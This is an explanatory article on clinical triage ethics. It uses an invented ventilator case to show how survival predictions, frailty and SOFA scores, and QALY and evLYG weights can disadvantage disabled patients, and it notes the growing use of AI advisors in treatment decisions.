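# When AI triage scores conflict with a patient's own account of a life worth living

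## The disagreement and the decisions in which it arises

Hospitals and health systems use numbers to help decide who receives treatment. Some predict survival, others rate how frail a person was before falling ill, and others put a weight on the quality of the life that treatment would prolong. Increasingly, these numbers come from or pass through a clinical AI advisor, meaning software, including a language model, that recommends or ranks treatment for a clinician, a patient or a triage team. The patient may see her life differently, and may want treatment when the numbers weigh against it or refuse it when they weigh in its favor.

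An invented case illustrates the disagreement. The patient is 45 and has muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. She uses a wheelchair, and at night a ventilator helps her breathe through a mask. She comes into hospital with pneumonia, and her doctors expect she will soon need invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for her through a tube in the windpipe. Four figures describe her situation.

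| Figure | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving with invasive ventilation | 60% | A prediction model |
| Life expectancy if she survives | 15 years | An estimate for someone with her condition |
| Weight for her usual health | 0.40 | A survey of the general population |
| Her rating of her own life | 0.90 | The patient |

The last two figures are on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The 60% and the 15 years are forecasts, which later events can confirm or contradict. The 0.40 and the 0.90 are valuations of the same life, one by people in the survey, who judged a description of a state of health, and one by the patient, who judged the life she has. Further tests of her lungs will not resolve the difference between them.

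### One score in two decisions

If the intensive care unit has empty beds, the patient and her doctors face a treatment decision, meaning a choice about one patient when no one else is waiting for the same resource. They compare her future with the tube to her future without it. If she will almost certainly die without it, both valuations favor ventilation. Multiplying the chance of survival by the years and by the weight gives 3.6 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life multiplied by a weight for health) with the survey's figure and 8.1 with her own, compared with almost none without ventilation. A doctor who advised against the tube because her life "scores 0.40" would be misreading the number, since anything above 0 counts as better than being dead.

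The 60% chance of survival matters more here, as information for her. If the model is right, about four in ten patients like her die despite the tube. Some survivors may also go home weaker than they came in, which the 0.40 doesn't reflect because it describes only her usual health. Whether the chance of survival is worth weeks in intensive care depends on what she would accept, which neither the model nor the survey measures.

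Suppose the unit has only one bed left, and a second invented patient also needs it. He has a 50% chance of survival, the same 15 years and a survey weight of 0.80. Choosing between them is an allocation decision, which determines who receives a resource when there is too little for all who could benefit. On survival alone she comes first, by 60% to 50%. On QALYs, the order depends on the weight given to her quality of life, which made no difference to the treatment decision. She comes second with the survey weight, by 3.6 to 6.0, and first with her own rating, by 8.1 to 6.0. However, the last comparison uses her opinion of her life and strangers' opinion of his, and nobody has asked him.

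Such shortages are best known from emergencies. Crisis standards of care are the rules for rationing treatment when an emergency exhausts hospital capacity, and COVID-19 prompted authorities in many places to write or revise them. But shortages can also be chronic. The paper *Severe cognitive disability, medically complex children and long-term ventilation* reports that nursing for one such child costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, that nurses are hard to recruit, and that the children may return often to intensive care units that are short of beds for others.

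A ward that has never declared a crisis may still be making allocation decisions, sometimes without admitting it. A doctor might tell a patient that ventilation is "not in her interests" when the real reason is that someone else may need the last bed tonight. The doctor has then presented an allocation decision as a treatment decision, and the patient cannot contest the real reason because she has not heard it. Software can make this worse, because an advisor that receives only her chart has no information about who else is waiting. The people who deploy it therefore have to specify whether it is for treatment or allocation decisions.

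### Wanting what the score disfavours, refusing what it favours

Two English court cases involved patients on opposite sides of this conflict. Neither case involved a score, but in each a severely disabled person feared, or was living with, someone else's judgement about whether to prolong their life.

Oliver Leslie Burke was 45 and used a wheelchair because of a degenerative brain condition. It would eventually leave him unable to swallow, but he expected to remain mentally competent almost until death. He wanted treatment, and he challenged guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, because he feared that doctors would stop feeding him by tube after deciding that "his life is no longer worth living". The Court of Appeal's *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005) quotes that phrase from the lower court judge. The appeal judges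 set aside the declarations he had won. They also said he had no reason for his main fear, because his carers would not be entitled to withdraw feeding that was keeping him alive while he could still tell them he wanted it. The Judicial Communications Office's *Judgment Summary* (2005) added that the result did not mean Mr Burke had lost.

In February 2001 a malformation of blood vessels in Ms B's spinal cord left her unable to move below the neck and wholly dependent on a ventilator. That spring she asked the hospital to switch it off. The dispute was about whether she had decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical decision. Two psychiatrists found that she did, and staff began preparing to switch off the ventilator, but both psychiatrists then changed their reports and the hospital stopped the preparations. In August an independent psychiatrist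 judged her competent, but the ventilator stayed on, and the following January she went to court. The High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) describes the case as "not about the best interests of the patient but about her mental capacity". Her doctors' hopes for rehabilitation could not settle whether she had capacity. According to *In re B*, a summary of the ruling, the judge found that the hospital had committed a trespass by treating her against her wishes.

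Two doctors reported that in late April 2001 Ms B said she was relieved that nobody had switched the ventilator off. By the autumn she was again refusing rehabilitation. What a patient says can change within weeks, which is a good reason to ask more than once.

The invented patient might want the tube while a triage rule ranks her low. She might also refuse it, and her rating of 0.90 would not make the refusal a mistake, because a person can love her life and still decline a treatment that may leave her on a ventilator day and night. A rating alone is therefore not enough, and the patient's own account has to cover how good her life is, what she would accept to keep it and what she would refuse.

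The decision is also urgent, because sedation for the tube will probably take away her capacity to make it. After that, someone else, called a surrogate, may have to decide for her. In the United States, according to *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support*, a patient keeps through her surrogate the same rights she had when she could decide for herself.

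### Why a refusal binds and a request may not

A refusal requires other people to leave the patient's body alone. They can comply without giving up anything they were entitled to, and if she declines the bed, it becomes free for someone else. Her reasons therefore need not persuade anybody. In Ms B's case, the High Court repeated that a competent patient may refuse "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all". The court considered the sanctity of life and the distress of staff who had cared for Ms B for a year, but held that her right to decide prevailed over both.

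A request is different because a professional with her own judgement has to act on it. *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a US article on resuscitation as a default, gives the example of a patient with a blocked bowel, who may refuse surgery but whom nobody supposes can insist on an inappropriate operation. In *JJ v Spectrum* (2023), English judges refused to declare that a man's health provider could not lawfully stop him choosing his own diet. The judge at first instance had observed that nobody could compel professionals to give treatment they believed to be against the patient's clinical needs. A 2017 Italian statute contains a similar rule, which *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic as a source of unprecedented bioethical and biolaw issues* applies to intensive care.

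This argument protects a doctor's judgement that a treatment will not work or will do more harm than good, but it does not obviously protect a judgement that the treatment will work but the life it saves is a poor one. At a 60% chance of survival, ventilation is a reasonable treatment for the invented patient, so if a bed is free, the argument gives her doctors little ground for withholding it. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* weakens the case for withholding treatment further. It accepts that patients are not usually thought to have a right to demand treatment, but points out that a physician who refuses what other physicians would provide does compromise the patient's autonomy.

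Scarcity is a much stronger reason to turn her down, because admitting her would deprive another patient of the bed. The triage team can see from her 0.90 how much she stands to lose. But the man who needs the same bed also stands to lose his life, and a rule that gave the bed to whoever valued life most would favor whoever answered most emphatically. Her account therefore cannot secure the bed for her in the way that a refusal can prevent intubation.

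The usual case for ranking patients is that scarce treatment should go to those who will benefit most, so the ranking depends on what counts as benefit. The invented patient goes first if benefit means survival, but her disability moves her back if survival is weighted by health, using a figure that she disputes. *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* (Zhu, Brenna and colleagues, 2022) argues that protocols built to maximise benefit marginalise people with greater medical needs. It adds that a stable disability can raise frailty and organ-failure scores without making an early death any more likely. Her account is still evidence in that argument, because it challenges the use of 0.40 as a fact about her and gives those who write the rule a reason to ask whether it should include such weights at all.

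The difference in moral standing holds even when the physical act is the same. *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?* (Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson, 2020) discusses taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another who may benefit more, and argues that withdrawing treatment is ethically no different from withholding it. A doctor who reallocated a ventilator this way would turn off the same kind of machine that Ms B asked to have turned off. But the patient losing the ventilator has not asked for this, so only a defensible rule for sharing ventilators could justify the act.

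### Where AI enters

The invented patient, her nurse and her doctor might each consult a different system about the same pneumonia. Most US hospitals already run predictive models in their electronic records, mainly to forecast how inpatients will fare, and her 60% could come from one of these. Some emergency departments also use automated triage scores. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* describes KATE, which analyses a patient's data and history and alerts the emergency nurse when a different level of urgency may fit better. Language models have spread fastest. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of OpenEvidence, a clinical information platform, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026 among the US clinicians studied. Of their queries,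 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management. Patients use language models too, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 22% of US adults use chatbots for information about treatments. AI's role is also growing. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) reports that US federal health agencies are testing AI in patient care that physicians typically handle.

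A system that recommends treatment also has to favor some values over others when they conflict. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, to 25 physicians and 12 language models, among them GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models answered every dilemma ten times, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, with no sign that their answers varied more where the physicians disagreed. Most of the models weighed the values within the range found among individual physicians. The worry is that a hospital relying on one AI advisor gives every patient the same leaning, whereas a patient who disagrees with one doctor can look for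 another.

### The order of work

Anyone who builds, buys, uses or judges an advisor for a patient like this one has to answer the questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Identify the decision. Is anyone else waiting for the bed, the machine or the staff?
2. Read the score. Find out what it predicts or values, whose data or opinions lie behind it, and how well it holds for one person with her disability.
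3. Obtain her own account while she can still give it, and establish who will speak for her under sedation.
4. If the bed is free, combine the prediction with what she would accept.
5. If others need the bed, apply a rule that people chose and published before any of the patients arrived.
6. Keep both kinds of decision within the law, which limits what a score may do.
7. Test the advisor on cases in which patient and score disagree, including cases in which she says no.

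## How QALYs put a number on a life, and whose judgement it records

The 0.40 in the invented patient's case reflects the judgement of people who have never met her. A patient contributes to such a weight only by describing her health on a questionnaire. Members of the public say how much life they would give up to avoid health like that, and economists average their answers.

### From a questionnaire to a weight

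The EQ-5D, one of the most widely used questionnaires for this purpose, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five answers to each question, from no problems (1) to the most severe (5). The answers form one of 3,125 possible five-digit profiles. If the invented patient cannot walk, has severe difficulty washing and dressing, moderate difficulty with her usual activities, slight pain and no anxiety, her profile is 54321. Her weight of 0.40 is also invented and does not come from a published table. The questionnaire doesn't record what her usual activities are or how much they mean to her, and anyone else who gives the same five answers gets the same weight.

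Researchers have two main ways of valuing a profile. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living in that state for *t* years and then dying. The alternative is a shorter life of *x* years in full health. The interviewer varies *x* until the person finds the two equally good, and then

weight = *x* / *t*

Somebody who thinks four years in full health are as good as ten years in the patient's state gives that state a weight of 4/10, or 0.40.

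In a standard gamble, the person chooses between staying in the state for certain and taking a treatment that brings full health with probability *p* and immediate death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference. Since full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0,

weight = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

A weight of 0.40 therefore means accepting a 60% risk of immediate death for a 40% chance of full health. The patient's own 0.90 means she would give up at most one year in ten, or take at most a 10% risk of death, to be free of her disability. The two methods often give somewhat different weights, partly because answers to the gamble also depend on how people feel about risk.

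The newest UK weights come from time trade-offs. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues (2026) interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults about 102 of the 3,125 profiles. Each person valued ten, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. That is an average of fewer than 120 valuations for each of the 102 profiles, and the weights for all 3,125 come from a statistical model fitted to those valuations.

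Respondents could also judge a state worse than being dead. For such states, the time trade-off puts ten years of full health before the ten years in the state, and respondents say how many healthy years alone would be just as good. Someone who answers six would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten years in the state, so the weight is (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4. The worst profile, 55555, has an average weight of −0.567.

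An average can also be a weight that no respondent gave. If half the respondents gave the patient's state 0.70 and the other half 0.10, the published figure would still be 0.40.

### What QALYs are for

The weight then enters the multiplication that gave the invented patient her QALYs:

0.60 × 15 × 0.40 = 3.6 expected QALYs

With her own rating, the total was 8.1 QALYs. Without a quality weight, it is 9 expected years of life. Full analyses add up the years one by one because survival and health change over time, and they usually count later years for somewhat less.

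Health economists use this arithmetic mainly to compare programmes for a population. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to fund. To assess a treatment's value for money, it divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs the treatment brings. A NICE list of changes to its methods gives the current threshold as £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. A treatment that cost £90,000 more per patient and brought an average of 3.6 more QALYs would cost £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of that range. If NICE recommended it, eligible patients could have it whatever their own weights were.

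The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) is a US non-profit that assesses the value of drugs. Its *Value Assessment Framework* (2023) takes a population perspective, for decisions such as pricing and insurance coverage. The framework explains that a tool for individual patients and their doctors would instead have to weigh benefits and harms from the patient's own perspective. An AI advisor that showed a patient a QALY figure from an ICER report as the value of her treatment would be using the figure for a purpose ICER did not primarily intend.

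Using QALYs to rank two patients for one bed takes them even further from their purpose. A funding decision averages the weights of many patients and applies the result to all of them, whereas in a ranking the weight attached to one woman's disability directly lowers her own place. Small choices by the people who built the weights could then change the order of two very sick patients, even if those choices hardly affect the population average. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, scored the same 7,169 survey responses with the new UK weights and with an earlier set for England. The two averages were nearly identical, at 0.891 and 0.885, but among people who rated their own health as very bad, they were 0.243 and 0.313.

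### Whose weights should count

NICE requires weights that reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public. The usual argument is that the public pays for the health service, and that anyone may one day need any of its treatments. People who don't know which illness they will get can value all illnesses on one scale, whereas patients with a particular illness have a stake in the answer. Many patients also adapt to a disability, and if they rate their lives highly, relieving the disability appears to achieve little.

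A low weight for a disability counts against extending disabled people's lives but in favor of relieving their disabilities, and a higher weight has the opposite effect. Suppose the invented patient were certain to live another 15 years with treatment, and that a cure for her muscular dystrophy existed. Together, the treatment and the cure would be worth 15 QALYs whatever the weight. With a weight of 0.40, keeping her alive accounts for 6 of those QALYs and curing her for 9. With a weight of 0.90, keeping her alive accounts for 13.5 and curing her for only 1.5.

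On 27 August 2026, NICE adopted the new UK weights in place of a set from the 1990s, according to Lamb (2026), *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. The new weights are higher on average and closer together, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation. They also give relatively less importance to mobility and self-care, and more to usual activities and to anxiety and depression.

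NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the evidence review for the change, estimates how the new weights would have affected 39 past decisions. For cancer medicines, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12%. For medicines that treated other conditions without extending life, it rose by a median of 59%. NICE cautions that the second estimate rests on only 11 results, most with very small QALY gains. It does not expect much effect on access, though it names people with multiple sclerosis and people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy among the groups who could lose out. Lamb, writing for the pharmaceutical industry's UK trade association, warns that patients could lose access to some medicines.

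Replacing the public's weights with patients' own would therefore raise the value assigned to saving disabled people's lives, but lower the value assigned to relieving their symptoms when funders decide which treatments to fund.

The case against public weights is that most respondents have never lived in the health states they value. People without a disability often rate life with it lower than people who have it do, and policymakers then treat those guesses as facts. Interviewers also ask a narrower question than defenders of public weights suppose. OHE points out that respondents consider their own health from a personal perspective and are not asked how the health system should share out its resources. When researchers do ask that about end-of-life care, many people put improving quality of life ahead of extending it, but the new weights tend to favor treatments that extend life. Cheng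 and colleagues add that recent critics doubt whether such interviews support any comparisons between people.

These objections are more serious when a hospital chooses between two patients than when a health system sets its budget. Across a whole budget, a low weight for a disability hurts disabled people in some decisions and helps them in others. When two patients need the same bed to survive, only life extension is at stake, so the low weight can only count against the disabled patient. The people who supplied that weight said how they would trade years of their own lives, not which patient should get the bed.

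### Double jeopardy

The philosopher John Harris made the best-known attack on this use of QALYs in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). He accepts them for choosing between treatments for the same patient. If a patient would rather have one healthy year than three in severe discomfort, the treatment that brings more QALYs is better for her. But this preference about her own life doesn't commit her to the view that someone else should live and she should die because the other person's year would be healthier.

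Harris argues that it is unjust for a disabled patient to suffer twice. Misfortune first leaves her with a poor quality of life, which then becomes the reason to refuse her life-saving treatment. As Harris puts it, "along come QALYs and finish her off". The survey weight does this to the invented patient, who loses the bed because of a disability she had before the pneumonia.

Harris's principle rules out counting life-years as well as weighting them for quality. He holds that each life counts for one, so doctors should save as many lives as they can, rather than as many life-years. In his example, six people could each gain one year, and a seventh could gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as each of theirs. A QALY calculation favors the seventh person, and Harris objects that this gives no value to the lives of the other six. Someone who rejects quality weights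 could still think that seven years matter more than one.

Singer, McKie and colleagues replied in defense of QALYs in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995). Pomona College's lecture notes on the dispute, *QALYs and the original position*, set out their argument. They pointed out that QALYs often favor people in poor health when the treatment improves quality of life, because such people have more to gain. They conceded that in life-saving decisions disabled patients can lose to patients who would return to full health. But they denied that this was unfair, and appealed to a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a rule without knowing who they will turn out to be. They argued that self-interested people behind the veil would give priority to whichever patient had the most to gain from being saved.

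The lecture notes suggest a clearer way to make the argument, which is to calculate what each rule offers someone equally likely to be either patient. In the invented case, giving the man the bed offers 0.5 × 6.0 = 3.0 expected QALYs and tossing a coin offers 2.4, so the veil seems to favor ranking by QALYs. However, the result depends on the survey weight. If the woman's life is worth 0.90 to her, giving her the bed offers 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05. Someone who might turn out to be her has far more reason to care how she experiences her life than how strangers imagine it. An argument from the interests of the person saved is therefore a poor defense of a weight that the person disputes.

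Harris also argued that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal interest in doing so, and that people behind a veil of ignorance might agree to something unjust, even slavery. The defenders of QALYs maintained their position on both the value of lives and the veil in a rejoinder, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*. The two sides disagree about whether someone whose life is better to live has a stronger claim to be saved, which a survey cannot settle.

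Health economists tend to give more practical answers. One is that most people would give up some of their remaining time for better health, so it is rational to count a year in poor health for less. But Harris rejects the step from a trade-off within one life to a comparison between two people's lives. Another answer is that critics have misunderstood how economists use the method. Nielsen (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, grants that analysts normally compare treatments for the same condition, use averages, and test the result against a threshold, and that all kinds of patients then get an approved treatment. This is a good defense of NICE, but not of a hospital that ranks individual patients by their QALYs. Even at NICE, Nielsen notes, giving low priority to medicines that disabled people need more often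 can disadvantage them indirectly.

A more difficult reply is that every alternative also has a fault. Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, imagine a clinic that can treat only one of two patients. If treated, Alice would live for 45 years, blind. Beth could have either 60 years, blind, or 35 years in full health, and she prefers the 35. Choosing Alice's 45 years over Beth's 60 would favor the smaller benefit. Giving Beth the 60 years would override her wishes without benefiting anyone. Choosing Beth's 35 years over Alice's 45 would favor Beth only because she would not be blind. A rule that avoids all three results must rank Beth's 60 years above Alice's 45, Alice's 45 above Beth's 35, and Beth's 35 above her 60, which is circular. Beckstead and Ord conclude that any rule must accept one of these four faults, and that discrimination against disabled people is not clearly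 the worst.

Their argument shows that dropping quality weights from a general rule has a drawback. But the circle arises only when a patient can choose between a longer life with a disability and a shorter one without it. Neither invented patient has that choice, so ignoring the weights in their case overrides nobody's wishes.

Nielsen identifies the part of Harris's objection that seems most secure, his objection to weighting years by quality. Nielsen separates discrimination by lifespan, which gives a disabled patient lower priority because she will live less long, from discrimination by quality, which counts each of her years for less, and argues that the first is easier to justify. In his example, a hospital can fund one of two treatments, each for ten patients. One group includes one disabled patient and the other includes five. Each disabled patient would gain 15 years at a weight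 of 0.8, and each of the others 20 years in full health. The first group gains 192 QALYs and the second 160. Of the 32 QALYs between them, 20 come from the years themselves and 12 from the weights. On Nielsen's view, the hospital may count the 20 but should not count the 12. For the invented patients, the years are equal and the woman has the better chance of survival, so the weight alone puts her second.

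Negative weights make the problem worse. Schneider (2022) points out in *The QALY is ableist* that prolonging life in a state "worse than dead" produces negative QALYs, so the calculation treats saving that person as a loss. In the survey that Cheng and colleagues analysed, 1.2% of adults had a weight below zero under the new UK weights, and 0.7% did under the earlier set for England. All of them were living in private households and were well enough to fill in the questionnaire. An AI advisor should not tell a doctor that keeping one of them alive would do harm when the only evidence is five ticked boxes.

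### Counting every added year equally

In December 2018, as O'Day and Mezzio, in *Demystifying ICER's Equal Value of Life Years Gained Metric*, recount, ICER introduced a measure designed to meet the objection. The equal value of life years gained (evLYG) gives every year that a treatment adds the same weight, whatever the patient's disability. Healthcare Economist (2023), a blog, explains that ICER sets this weight at 0.851, the average for US adults, whereas an earlier proposal by Erik Nord and others set it at 1. Improvements in health during years that the patient would have lived anyway still count as they do in QALYs:

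evLYG = 0.851 × years of life added + improvement in weight × years the patient would have lived anyway

Ventilation adds almost all of the invented patient's expected years, so only the first part matters. Her result is 0.60 × 15 × 0.851 = 7.7 QALYs, and the man's is 0.50 × 15 × 0.851 = 6.4 QALYs.

| Measure | Her | Him | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs, survey weights for both | 3.6 | 6.0 | Him |
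| QALYs, her own rating and his survey weight | 8.1 | 6.0 | Her |
| evLYG, with ICER's weight | 7.7 | 6.4 | Her |
| Expected life-years, unweighted | 9.0 | 7.5 | Her |

When the patients would die without treatment, evLYG always ranks them in the same order as unweighted life-years, since it multiplies everyone's years by the same number. This removes double jeopardy from the choice, and neither patient has to rate a life. However, the value evLYG gives to a year of the woman's life is still slightly below her own rating of 0.90.

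Economists object that evLYG gives inconsistent results. Suppose two ways of ventilating the patient offered the same survival, but one left her at her usual 0.40 and the other, with better rehabilitation, at 0.60. Compared with no ventilation, both score 7.7, so the rehabilitation appears to be worth nothing. Compared directly with each other, the option with rehabilitation scores 1.8 more, because she would live those years under either option and the measure now counts the difference in quality. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) shows that failures of this kind are widespread in the measure and can hurt disabled people themselves.

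Lakdawalla and Doctor prefer generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), which compares a patient's health after treatment with her health before the illness. The invented patient would return to the life she had before the pneumonia, so her years would count in full, for a total of 9. They would count for less if intensive care left her weaker. Lakdawalla and Doctor acknowledge that GRACE avoids discrimination only under certain conditions.

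Disability and patient organisations have different complaints. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) in the US still objects to evLYG, as does the Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), a US advocacy group. PIPC cites a 2022 criticism by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, that the measure still relies on general surveys to value quality of life. This is true of the second part of the formula, so a treatment that eases a disability without extending life gets the same value as in a QALY calculation.

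PIPC also objects that evLYG gives less value to treatments for people with shorter life expectancies, many of whom are disabled. If muscular dystrophy left the invented patient only 8 years, her score would fall to 4.1 and the man would get the bed. Nielsen's distinction matters here because the patient would now lose because of her lifespan. Whether that is acceptable is a separate question from whether 0.40 fairly describes her life, and evLYG addresses only the second. In March 2026 PIPC was still opposing legislation that did not rule out evLYG as well as QALYs.

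ICER still reports QALYs alongside evLYs, as its *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY* explains. US law restricts federal programmes' use of QALYs, but some private insurers use ICER's work when deciding what to cover, according to ISPOR's *The QALY Turns 50*. An advisor that draws on an ICER report may find two values for the same drug, so its developers have to decide which one to show and tell users what that value leaves out.

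## What frailty scores and survival predictions can say about one patient

When the invented patient's doctors make their decision, they can't know whether she will survive. The 60% estimate is based on what happened to other patients, and it is fair for her only if they resembled her in the ways that affect survival. Few patients in a hospital's records are 45, use a wheelchair and sleep with a ventilator.

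### How the scores work

The Clinical Frailty Scale (CFS) is a nine-level rating of how fit or dependent a person was before the present illness. A clinician picks the level that best fits the person's illnesses, daily functioning and cognition, which is why *A scoping review of the Clinical Frailty Scale* (Church, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) calls it a judgement-based tool. The descriptions below follow *Assessing Frailty in the General Medical Clinic of a Tertiary Hospital*, and the level names come from a 2020 revision described in *To Be Frail or Not to Be Frail*.

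| Level | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very fit | Exercises regularly, among the fittest for their age |
| 2 | Fit | No active symptoms of disease, but less fit than level 1 |
| 3 | Managing well | Medical problems under control, not regularly active |
| 4 | Very mild frailty | Independent, but symptoms limit activities |
| 5 | Mild frailty | Needs help with more demanding daily tasks, such as shopping |
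| 6 | Moderate frailty | Needs help with all outside activities and some personal care |
| 7 | Severe frailty | Needs help with all personal care, but is not at high risk of dying within six months |
| 8 | Very severe frailty | Completely dependent and approaching the end of life |
| 9 | Terminally ill | Expected to live less than six months, but not otherwise evidently frail |

The scale came out of the Canadian Study of Health and Aging in 2005. *The Gap Between Clinical Research and Standard of Care*, a review of frailty scales in surgery, reports that the study's 2,305 participants were all 65 or over, and that mortality rose by 21.2% with each level. The invented patient needs help with washing and dressing, so a clinician would probably put her at level 6 or 7. But she is 20 years younger than the youngest participants, so the study provides no evidence about what those levels mean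 at her age.

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates the present illness. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, and a higher total, up to 24, means worse organ failure. The score dates from 1996. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) revised the thresholds and added modern treatments.

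| Organ system | Measure | 0 points in SOFA-2 | 4 points in SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, 3 to 15 | 15 | 3 to 5 |
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in | Above 300 mm Hg | 75 mm Hg or below, with ventilatory support |
| Circulation | Mean blood pressure and drugs that raise it | 70 mm Hg or above, no drugs | High-dose drugs or a mechanical pump |
| Liver | Bilirubin | 1.2 mg/dL or below | Above 12 mg/dL |
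| Kidneys | Creatinine and urine output | Creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL or below | Dialysis, or a need for it |
| Clotting | Platelets per microlitre | Above 150,000 | 50,000 or below |

Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that SOFA's designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death. Many US crisis standards nevertheless adopted it to estimate who would survive. Hospitals cannot simply substitute SOFA 2.0 for the original score in an existing protocol. When Ranzani and colleagues rescored 289,000 US patients, 49% kept the same total, 11% got a higher one and 40% got a lower one, typically by three points.

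The ISARIC 4C score covers only COVID-19. An international research network built it during the pandemic from the records of UK hospital patients with the disease. It adds up points for age, sex, other illnesses, breathing rate, blood oxygen, consciousness and two blood tests. Summers and Suntharalingam (2024), in *Intensive care*, an expert report for the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, call it the most accurate score to date for people in hospital with COVID-19. But it came too late for the peak of the first wave, and it is not in general clinical use. It would apply to the invented patient only if COVID-19 had caused her pneumonia.

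Machine-learning models replace fixed points with weights fitted to thousands of past records with known outcomes. Software adjusts the weights until the predicted risks match those outcomes as closely as possible. It then applies the weights to a new patient's data, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and returns a probability. Some newer systems are language models that read a written description of the case.

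The outcome that developers choose to predict matters as much as the method. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* lists one model that predicts hospital admission, developed from 425,087 US emergency visits, and another that predicts the triage level of patients at a French hospital, but neither predicts survival. A model trained on triage levels can at best reproduce the judgement of the staff who assigned them.

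### Stable disability counted as acute illness

SOFA scores the brain using the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives 1 to 4 points for opening the eyes, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement. A healthy person who has never spoken but is wide awake and follows instructions scores 4 + 1 + 6 = 11. In the original SOFA, a coma score of 10 to 12 adds 2 points, according to *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis*. In SOFA-2, a coma score of 9 to 12 also adds 2.

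Suppose this person gets pneumonia, which adds 4 points for the lungs and circulation. With the 2 points for not speaking, the total is 6. A widely copied protocol from Pennsylvania gave first priority to patients with scores below 6, so those 2 points would move the patient to the second group. They would also distort a forecast. Ranzani and colleagues found that each extra SOFA-2 point multiplied the odds of dying in intensive care by 1.378, so 2 points would multiply the odds by about 1.9 and raise a 20% risk of death to 32%.

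SOFA-2 partly fixes this. If staff cannot assess all three parts of the coma scale, they use movement alone, and a patient who can give a thumbs-up on request scores 0. This works only if the person scoring knows that the silence is lifelong and applies the rule. Software that receives only the total coma score of 11 cannot apply it. The rule also doesn't help someone with a severe learning disability who never follows instructions, even when well.

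Other parts of the revised score also count long-standing conditions. Lobo and colleagues write that its instructions distinguish chronic organ failure from acute deterioration, but the scoring table gives 4 points for long-term dialysis, even on the days between sessions. It also treats long-term ventilation at home as advanced support. A patient without such support can normally score no more than 2 for the lungs, however low the blood oxygen, so the invented patient could score 3 or 4 with a blood oxygen result that would give someone else 2. The score can also be too low, because creatinine comes from muscle and a woman with muscular dystrophy may have a reassuring result while her kidneys are failing.

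The CFS has a similar weakness because it treats mobility and the need for care as signs of how well the body can recover. Summers and Suntharalingam warn that in people with stable conditions, such as cerebral palsy or a learning disability, a high score may reflect only the disability. They add that teams referring patients to intensive care often forget that the scale describes the person two weeks before admission. In March 2020 NICE recommended the scale for adults admitted to hospital, then corrected its guidance within days.

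An older woman who has reached level 7 after two years of falls and weight loss has probably lost much of her ability to recover, whereas the invented patient may have needed the same help for a decade. But ignoring the invented patient's disability would also be a mistake. Although her use of a wheelchair has little bearing on her chance of surviving pneumonia, her weak breathing muscles matter a good deal because they make it harder to come off a ventilator. A good prediction would take account of this weakness without counting the wheelchair against her.

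### What the AUC measures

Researchers usually summarise a score's accuracy as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the score gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a score that ranked every such pair correctly would have an AUC of 1.

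Ranzani and colleagues found an AUC of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original SOFA in data on about a million intensive care patients. This means that if you compare a patient who survived with one who died, the survivor had the worse score roughly one time in five.

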